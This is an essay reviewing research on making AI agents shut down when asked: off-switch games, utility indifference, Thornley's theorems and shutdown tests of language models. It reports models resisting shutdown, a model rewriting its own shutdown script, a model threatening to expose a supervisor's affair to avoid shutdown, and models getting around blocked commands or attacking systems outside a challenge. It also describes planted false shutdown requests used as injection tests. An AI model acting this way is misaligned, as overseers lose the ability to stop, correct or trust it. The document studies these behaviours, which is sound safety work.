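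Agents that see only their own actions can still satisfy the definition if they receive a signal whenever a human has interrupted any of them and ignore those rounds. This works because, in the model, interruptions affect which actions the agents take but do not depend on how those actions turn out. Ignoring rounds because of their outcome would distort learning. For example, the warehouse robot would conclude that it never rains if it ignored every trip on which it rained.

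### Stops as evidence

A safely interruptible agent doesn't learn from interruptions, even though they may reflect something the human knows. A supervisor who stops a robot at the edge of a cliff usually has a good reason. But if the reward function doesn't account for cliffs, a safely interruptible robot will keep walking to the edge, and she will have to stop it each time.

Much current work in robotics takes the opposite approach and trains robots to avoid interventions. *RLIF* (2023) derives the reward from an expert's decisions about when to intervene, and *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the last few steps before an intervention, the final one most heavily. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In one test, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A lander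 trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground.

Their remedy penalises stops but also keeps the lander close to its earlier policy, which already contained some knowledge of how to land. In a test with a simulated expert who judged each move, this raised the success rate from 62% to 99%. When the stops came 32 steps late, the original method almost never succeeded, while theirs still succeeded 99% of the time. The method learns well from stops, but it still rewards the robot for not being stopped. A robot that could disable the switch would therefore have a reason to do so, unless staying close to its earlier policy prevented it.

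Pronovost and colleagues found that a robot learns to avoid stops even when they carry no penalty if the program treats a stop as the natural end of the task, because the robot then loses all later rewards. They instead record that the episode was cut short and, as in Q-learning, add an estimate of what the robot could have earned from that point.

### Does this apply to language models?

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods. In a simple version, the model attempts a task several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Leike and colleagues list these methods as not safely interruptible, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods could easily be made so. The simple version scores only the attempts the model made and, unlike Q-learning, doesn't estimate the best possible continuation.

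Recent papers don't settle this question, and some use "interruption" in a different sense. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) and *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) test how well models handle interruptions or new instructions mid-task, not what they learn from being stopped.

The closest evidence comes from a routine interruption in training language models, in which a program cuts off any response that exceeds a maximum length. *DAPO* (2025) reports that penalising these responses, its default, can punish sound reasoning merely for being long, and that excluding them made training much more stable. But *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that penalising them taught the model to write shorter responses. The model had adapted to the interruption, as its developers wanted in this case. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), exclusion helped when the limit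 was short and hurt when it was long. Exclusion can also leave too little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that stalled because most responses in each batch had reached the limit.

Suppose a coding agent has one method that succeeds 60% of the time and a slower, more thorough one that succeeds 80% of the time when it can finish. If random power cuts stop half of the slow attempts and training counts these as failures, the slow method appears to succeed only 40% of the time, and the agent learns to avoid it. Excluding the stopped attempts restores the correct figure of 80%, because the cuts are random. Stops by a human are harder to correct for, because she doesn't choose them at random.

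The agent might have a reckless method that succeeds half the time instead of the slow one, and a supervisor might stop every attempt that is about to fail. If training excludes the stopped attempts, the reckless method appears to succeed every time, so the agent learns to prefer it. If training counts them as failures, the agent correctly prefers the careful method, but it would also gain by hiding its failures from the supervisor.

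A better approach would be to estimate what each stopped attempt would have earned, as Pronovost and colleagues do for robots. For a language model, this estimate would have to be reliable even for unfinished work. If the supervisor always stops a dangerous kind of attempt, training includes no completed examples of it. Q-learning gets that information because the agent sometimes ignores the button, which nobody should allow when the attempt could do serious harm. Developers could let such attempts finish in a simulation, as long as the simulation is accurate enough and the agent doesn't behave differently there.

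## Building willingness to shut down into an agent's preferences

A safely interruptible agent has no reason to keep its off switch working, and an agent in the off-switch game has a reason only while it expects the human's decision to be useful. Another approach is to give the agent preferences that make it accept shutdown regardless of what it knows or how wrong its main goal is.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the pressing. The agent should also pass this behaviour on to any system it builds and to later versions of itself, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. None of the proposals they examined met all of these requirements.

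### Compensating the agent

The main proposal goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. This gives little protection, because a capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He therefore considers an AI that doesn't care whether the person presses the detonator.

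In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives a utility U_S for shutting down, plus a bonus

θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 100 from its task and 0 from shutting down, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Without a bonus for being shut down, it expects 70 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables the button, which reduces its reward by 1. With a bonus of 100, it expects 100 if it leaves the button alone, so it has no reason to disable it. The bonus has to be exact, because with a bonus of 120 the agent would try to get itself shut down.

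Carey's faulty agent showed that under such schemes an agent still disables the switch if doing so helps its task even slightly. Soares and colleagues found other weaknesses. The compensated agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, because a press makes no difference to the utility it expects. If the button breaks, and the agent expects a utility of 99 from fixing it and 100 from ignoring it, it leaves the button broken. It builds a helper that doesn't respond to the button if that lets it do the task slightly better. It also doesn't prepare to be stopped, for example by putting down a heavy load.

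The bonus can even lead the agent to seek shutdown when things go badly. Suppose the task is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, so the agent expects 60. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the task is going badly, an unpressed button implies a result of 100, and the bonus rises to match. The agent then expects 100 whether or not the button is pressed, although the task is no more likely to go well than before.

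Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard than indifference to whether the shutdown switch is pressed. The agent should also want to preserve the switch, even if it can rewrite its own program.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to tampering

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty isn't limited to agents that maximise expected utility. In his model, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the probability of a press is 30% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one, and that its choice affects nothing else. His main theorem has six premises:

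1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind if some probability moves from one to the other.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
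6. If it prefers one outcome to another, it wants the better one to be more likely.

If such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will try to prevent the press, because doing so raises its chance of the preferred outcome from 70% to 90%. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause a press.

This argument would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's next theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference if its preferences are *complete*, meaning that it ranks any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. His example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long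 one. Since it prefers 3 facts in a long run to 2 in a long run, it must also prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run.

Although tampering with the shutdown button usually takes effort, a patient agent may still do it, because it will accept a loss now for a larger gain later. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first will also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. Making the agent less patient would reduce this incentive but also make the agent less useful.

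Given the third premise, one option is to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that loses reward whenever it blocks someone's way to the button may learn to avoid only that, and still hide its conduct, make threats or build a decoy button. Even an agent with a general dislike of tampering might not dislike it enough to pass up an unusually good opportunity.

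### Preferences only between runs of the same length

As a remedy, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a whole course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent that discovers facts would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when the trajectories are equally long, but it would have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

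Having no preference between run lengths is different from being indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long run will choose the long run if it offers a fourth fact. An agent with no preference between them will still have none if the long run offers 4 facts, or even 100. It picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

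Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent is also *neutral*, meaning it never gives up anything it values to make one length more likely than another. Suppose that early shutdown has a probability of 50%, and that the agent discovers 4 facts if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late. With some effort, the agent can reduce the probability of early shutdown to 10%, but it then discovers only 3 facts if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The expected number of facts rises from 7 to 8.4, so an ordinary agent would resist early shutdown. A neutral agent compares 4 with 3 and 10 with 9, and does not resist because resisting yields fewer facts in both cases.

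To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same small gridworld many times and cannot tell the rounds apart. If it collects coins worth c in round i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The other factor lowers the reward for a length that the agent has chosen more than 1/k of the time. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run ten times in a row would get 0.59 for another perfect long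 run but 1.69 for a perfect short one. The agent can't alternate because it can't observe its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose between the two lengths at random with equal probability.

In these gridworlds, simple agents learned to randomise between lengths and to collect coins effectively within each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models. In unseen gridworlds, networks trained with DReST collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than networks trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The networks trained with an ordinary reward did better in the training gridworlds, so randomising may have reduced overfitting.

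The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written choices between good and bad runs of two lengths. On new tasks, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 49%, and Llama's fell from 79% to 50%. Both models still avoided the bad runs.

A harder test offered the models a choice they had not met in training. As in the example with 4 or 10 facts, they could accept a worse result at each length to make a long run more likely. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that the average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The effect of training thus extended to a new kind of choice, but only partly, since a neutral model would never make this trade. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying improved its result at every length, so it had partly learned a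 cruder rule than neutrality. In all these language-model tests, the model chose between written options and had no switch to disable.

### What a request changes

Thorstad objects that Thornley's main theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop could likewise change the agent's beliefs and preferences.

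A shutdown request can change an agent's beliefs a lot. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to an agent, except for a 0.1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000, so its expected value is about 9. If people are 50 times as likely to request a shutdown when a disaster is coming, a request raises the probability of disaster to about 4.8% and lowers the expected value of continuing to about −38. The agent should then shut down, and it satisfies all six of Thornley's premises. An agent might also prefer not to defy people. It would then violate the third premise, because it would care whether it had tampered with the button after a request.

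The off-switch game works through the change in belief, which helps only if the agent counts the disaster as a loss. An agent that merely respects shutdown requests doesn't need to share people's values, but it may still prefer not to receive such requests. Similarly, a dog that always drops things when told to may learn to eat them out of earshot. Thorstad's own formulation of the shutdown problem requires that the agent not try to prevent requests, and respect for requests doesn't guarantee this.

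Thorstad, however, objects to using the theorem to argue that AI threatens human survival. He points out that an agent can fail to do everything people want without being so indifferent to them that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He is right that the theorem doesn't show that agents that indifferent are likely, because it shows only what follows from a preference about the button, not how common that preference will be after a request.

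Thorstad makes a related objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the right behaviour in training. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move to other states, some of which it can keep returning to. If a reward function leads the agent to shut down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these recurring states gives another function that leads it to avoid shutdown, provided the agent is patient enough. When there are many such states, most of the possible reward functions therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained models generalise, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

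### The price of neutrality

Thorstad also objects that neutral agents give up too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by moving over a button that delays shutdown. Suppose it can collect one coin in two steps and two coins in five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would collect 50.5 on average and the ordinary one 100. The neutral agent would still get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

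Cullen and colleagues, who include Thornley, acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But an agent that did well by that measure would have to prefer longer runs, so it might resist shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and the group plans to test this.

The loss in Thorstad's example arises because the agent decides how long it runs. If a person makes that decision, the neutral agent collects as many coins as the ordinary one. Designers who want an agent they can shut down presumably want to make that decision themselves, so they could avoid much of this loss.

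Some loss is unavoidable because the stronger form of neutrality that Thornley derives makes the agent ignore how likely it is to run for a long or short time. Suppose one plan yields 10 if the agent runs for a long time and nothing if it is shut down early, another yields 6 either way, and the probability of early shutdown is 1%. The first plan is worth 9.9 on average, but an agent that gives both outcomes equal weight values it at 5 and chooses the second. It loses 3.9 on average, even though it has no control over when it stops.

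Neutral agents might also create other agents that resist shutdown. In a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, Thornley concedes that same-length preferences alone don't rule this out. He adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide its attempts, so people would probably notice them.

### Giving shutdown strict priority

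Benavoli and colleagues propose an agent that still cares about its tasks but ranks obeying a shutdown command above them. They first consider a bonus for obeying. The bonus must depend on the human's current command, because an agent that received it for every shutdown would seek shutdown. This dependence is hard to learn from the human's choices. If the data don't record which command she had given, the agent learns only whether she more often wanted it to shut down or continue, and will then seek or resist shutdown accordingly. They therefore suggest building the bonus in and letting the agent learn only her preferences about tasks.

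Any finite bonus for obeying a shutdown command fails if the agent has enough tasks left. Suppose each task is worth 10 and obeying earns a bonus of 25. An agent with two tasks left will shut down on command, but one with three left will ignore the command, because finishing them is worth 30. An infinite bonus makes every obedient plan infinitely good, so the agent can't choose the best one.

Their solution is a *lexicographic* utility, under which the agent compares two plans by obedience first and considers the tasks only if the plans are equally obedient. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of obedience.

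Strict priorities cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else and so refuses to drive to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They consider shutdown easier, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But an agent that plans for future commands could face the same difficulty. If it can raise the probability of its future obedience by even one in a billion, it will put doing so before all its tasks.

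A finite bonus is enough if the total value of the tasks has a known upper limit, so the paper's title is too strong in saying that AI safety *requires* such utilities.

### Five objectives in order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, uses such a limit. Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives, in this order:

1. Propose each action and wait for the human's decision.
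2. Leave her access to the off switch unchanged.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid irreversible effects, by preserving the ability to pursue a range of other goals.
5. Do the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these objectives, with weights far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and an irreversible action incurs a penalty of at least 0.1 before weighting. Weights of 700, 500, 420, 400 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acts without asking loses 1,400, but can gain at most 1,260 from truthfulness, low impact and the task together.

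Nayebi proves that in a one-round, partially observable off-switch game, every optimal policy defers to the human, leaves the off switch alone and tells the truth, regardless of what each player knows or how often the human errs. This follows almost directly from rewarding the agent for waiting, but it is useful because an agent that must defer can still truthfully tell the human what she doesn't know, as in the first file-deletion game.

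A corrigible agent can still do harm, for instance if the human approves everything. Nayebi shows that the agent benefits her on balance if she is vigilant and shutdown itself does no harm, which are the conditions from *Human Control*.

He also bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. With the weights above, if the learned utility is never wrong by more than 0.02 and the agent's plan falls short of the best plan by at most 0.02, the probability of a violation is at most 0.6%. But this requires great accuracy, because the total utility has a range of more than 3,000.

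The result for many rounds holds only under very restrictive conditions. It assumes that every helper the agent creates inherits the same five objectives. It also requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum payoff. The margin that protects against irreversible effects is smaller than the weight of the fourth objective, while M is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must value a payoff in the next round at less than a ninth of the same payoff now. Even then, the bound on the probability of a violation quickly becomes useless, because with γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by about a billion. The proof therefore doesn't cover the patient agents that Thornley considers most likely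 to tamper.

If an attacker can rewrite the agent, no algorithm can always determine whether the agent will ever violate the conditions, because such an algorithm could also determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which is impossible. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible. A 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also penalises the agent for changing its own objectives or getting someone else to change them.

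The main drawback of this design is that it takes up the human's time, because the agent must wait for approval of every action. The agent resembles Freedman and Gleave's household robot, which asked before rinsing each plate.

### A switch with a loose wire

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the agent's goal. People get useful work from the agent by making its shutdown depend on doing that work. If it escapes their control, it should shut itself down instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this a less serious problem.

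We can compare these designs by supposing that the switch has a loose wire, which the agent could fix with a little effort. A compensated agent ignores the wire because fixing it takes time from its task. A neutral agent also ignores it, because a repair would worsen its result at every length and only make early shutdown more likely. The agent of Benavoli and colleagues considers only the command it has received, so it has no reason to fix the wire before someone orders a shutdown. The second objective of Nayebi's agent would even penalize the repair, because it counts any change in access to the switch, including an improvement. Soares and colleagues included a tendency to repair safety measures in their original requirements, but Nayebi's list omits it.

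| Design | Does it keep the switch working? | Does it seek shutdown? | What work is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| compensation | no repairs; disables the switch if this helps its task | sometimes, if its task is going badly | little |
| same-length preferences | no repairs; won't pay to disable the switch | no | gains from running longer, and from planning for the likeliest length |
| strict priority for commands | no repairs before a command | no | little, if obeying is certain to work |
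| five objectives | no repairs; won't disable the switch | no | the human must approve every action |
| shutdown as the goal | yes, in order to use it | yes | whatever it can avoid doing before shutdown |

An agent in the off-switch game would fix the wire. In the example of a hotel worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, a switch that fails half the time lowers Rob's expected payoff from deferring from 18 to 14, so he should repair it if doing so reduces his payoff by less than 4. He no longer has that reason once he is sure what the hotel is worth to her. Designers who want an agent to maintain its switch even then could make this part of its task. A neutral agent would then prefer a run in which it fixed the wire to an equally long one in which it didn't.

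## How people intervene and how AI systems respond to shutdown

People who supervise real robots have to decide whether to take the controls while the machine is already moving. They rarely get a proposal to consider first, as the human in the off-switch game does.

### When people take over from a robot

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model a supervisor who cannot see the robot's next action in advance and has to predict it. She takes over with probability

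Φ(value of her own action − expected value of the robot's action − c),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function and c is the effort of taking over.

In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose the supervisor sees a 10% chance that it will knock the jar off, her own action would be safe, and c is 1. If the jar is glass and the loss would be 30, the expected loss is 3 and she takes over with probability Φ(2), or about 98%. If it is plastic and the loss would be 5, the probability is about 31%. If taking over requires more effort and c is 3, the probabilities fall to 50% for glass and less than 1% for plastic.

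Unlike the noisily rational human in the off-switch game, who responds to an action's actual value, this supervisor responds to the value she expects. She can therefore miss a harmful action she didn't foresee and interrupt a good robot she distrusts. She also compares the robot with herself rather than with a switched-off robot, so she may take over from one that is doing useful work if she could do it much better.

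Korkmaz and Bıyık use the model to let a robot learn from the times a person doesn't intervene as well as from the times she takes over. How much the robot can infer when she doesn't intervene depends on c. With the glass jar, she would let the robot continue only 2% of the time if c is 1, but half the time if c is 3.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten participants, who supervised a robot arm trying to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. The participants first watched three attempts to learn what the robot could do, and could then take over whenever they liked. Their intervention rate was around 30–40%. The model predicted the takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or always guessing that nobody would intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current situation, whereas people may wait to see whether a robot recovers.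 It also assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately.

### Stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens before a person takes over from a robot. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded over the 24 runs. The researchers trained a separate agent on the same tasks and judged each step by that agent's estimate of how close the robot was to success.

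The robot's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What differed was its recent progress, which had usually stalled or reversed. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model a supervisor who intervenes with one probability if the estimated value has risen by less than some threshold over the last k steps, and with another probability otherwise. They compared this rule with one that responds to a poor current action and with random intervention at the observed rate:

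| Rule | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. Participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had asked them to do so, the rule's advantage partly reflects those instructions. The comparison also does not test MILE directly, because the rule about poor actions leaves out the supervisor's expectations, and a stall might lead her to expect a poor next action.

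In a second comparison, four people supervised robots that learned by six methods, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates. Simulated supervisors who followed the progress rule produced the same ranking, but those who followed either of the other two rules did not.

A supervisor who watches for stalls resembles the one in the bandit models, who judges an agent by its results over time. How well she protects people depends on whether harmful actions tend to follow stalls. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's actions are worth 1 and the rest −5, so acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. She stops a stalled agent 60% of the time and any other agent 5% of the time. If every harmful action follows a stall but only a tenth of the good ones do, the agent's incentive to defer, Δ, is 0.21. If harmful actions are no more likely than good ones to follow a stall, Δ is −0.04,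 because her stops are then as random as shutdowns caused by the thunderstorm. She is therefore a poor safeguard against an agent that makes steady progress towards the wrong result.

People were also better at noticing problems than at fixing them. The researchers estimated that a robot needed 3.2 times as many steps to finish after a typical human correction as after the best available action. During 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. Some of this gap may exist because participants had a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side, or because the controls were awkward. But a supervisor can be right to stop a robot and still choose a poor replacement action, in which case a pause would have been better than an override.

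Neither study examined permanent shutdown, and the tasks had low stakes. The studies show when people correct a clumsy robot, which may differ from when they would permanently shut down a useful one.

### A shutdown notice during a maths test

The best-known experiment on how AI systems respond to shutdown is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2026). As Thorstad describes it, thirteen language models had to solve maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted in 88–95% of runs.

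When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they explained that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the original instructions were ambiguous. Thorstad reports that they eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also telling the models how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems. The models complied even when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. They also complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems and stopping no longer conflicted with the task.

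This is good evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake. However, the coffee-fetching robot has no such drive either, and it would have no reason to resist shutdown after delivering the coffee, so both explanations predict the result after the task was finished. The effect of clearer instructions is harder to reconcile with a fixed objective, unless that objective includes following instructions.

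Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from the experiment that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe:

1. The models were not about to do any significant harm.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. The problem lay largely with Grok 4, one model of thirteen, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks.
4. Clearer instructions could remove the behaviour.

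The first reason is sound, since a model that ignores a notice during a maths test might still stop if someone warned it of a disaster. The second is somewhat weaker now that a later study covers many more tasks. The third is true only of the results after the researchers told the models to comply. Before that, all three of the most capable models resisted in most runs. The fourth is reassuring only if the people who deploy an agent foresee the conflict and write the necessary instruction.

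### Shutdown requests in the middle of real work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns existing records of agents at work into shutdown tests. It cuts a record off at some point, inserts a request to stop and lets a model continue. It uses 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (real software faults to repair), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' conversations with coding agents). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record, there are 63,000 tests.

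A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check the request's digital signature to verify that it came from the trusted operator. On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but the rates varied widely between models. On SWE-chat, Alibaba's Qwen model failed to comply in 6.1% of tests, while four of the seven models always complied.

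In an earlier version of the test, the request was plain text and the models had no way to check it. The researchers also hid false requests in files and query results that the models read as they worked. An agent should ignore these, because anyone might have put them there. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Obeyed a false request, no check |
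|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models could not check a request's signature, those that ignored false requests also tended to ignore genuine ones. A low rate of non-compliance is therefore not always good. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, stopped for almost anyone. Models complied much more often when they could check the signature, but that version of the test also told them explicitly who the operator was and how to stop, which may explain part of the increase.

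Some models carried on after confirming that a request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to comply came after a successful check. Another AI system sorted the models' stated reasons into categories. On Terminal-Bench, the most common was that the request looked suspicious (39%), followed by the importance of the task (22%). On SWE-bench, about half of the failures had no explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that ordered it to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

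In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, so it may have picked the wrong command rather than resisted stopping. A monitor that checked only for explicit refusals and postponements would have missed most failures on the two benchmarks, because the models usually just kept working.

The effect of the request's timing varied across datasets. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% when the request came early in the record to 1.2% when it came at the end, and more models objected that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked near the middle, and on SWE-chat it barely changed.

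Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether a model stops when asked, not whether it tries to prevent the request. Their co-author Thornley's theorem is about attempts to prevent it. Thorstad describes an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

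Results can also change when the model can access the shutdown mechanism. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports on an assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. In tests without added safeguards, the model altered its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases. This is far above its rates in ShutdownMod, though the two studies may have used different versions of the model. The 40% figure comes from scripted tests, and the researchers urge caution in interpreting it.

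### Denied actions and warnings

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the related question of what a model does after something blocks one of its actions. In one test, after a second AI system rejected a command as unsafe, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, where the obstacle was a warning or restriction in the working environment, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

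These obstacles are more like an override than a shutdown, because the task remains and the model may try another way to complete it. The gap between 0% and 19% also suggests that a model's compliance with one kind of restriction poorly predicts its compliance with another.

Clear instructions also made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for instance before a purchase. In simulated office work, this policy reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with harmful or unauthorised results from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, apparently because few of its runs had such results even without the policy.

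The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges. The model attacked systems outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked the user for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Asking and then acting without an answer does not count as deferring in the off-switch game.

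### Which model fits?

An agent that is uncertain about what humans want treats a request to stop as evidence that its action would do harm, while an agent with a fixed task treats the request as an obstacle. A language model may instead have to decide whether an instruction to stop takes precedence over an instruction to finish the work.

The last description seems to fit best. A single sentence about priorities reduced Grok 4's rate of shutdown resistance from 67% to 2%. That drop is hard to explain if the model's task was settled in advance. The sentence worked much like the strict priority for shutdown commands that Benavoli and colleagues want to build into an agent's preferences, but it was only in the prompt, and the model still ignored it in 2% of runs.

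The signature-check results fit the off-switch game less well. An agent that doubts whether a request is genuine should check the signature, because checking takes almost no effort. But few of the models whose output labeled a request suspicious on Terminal-Bench used the check.

Refusals after a successful check are harder to interpret. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request but postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. This could be attachment to the task, or it could be the reasoning of a well-meaning agent that knows something the human doesn't, as in the partially observable off-switch game. But such an agent could have told the operator about the repair and stopped.

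The three explanations also overlap. An instruction is evidence of what someone wants, so an agent uncertain about human wishes would also respond to the instruction's wording. An agent with a settled task would too if that task were to follow instructions.

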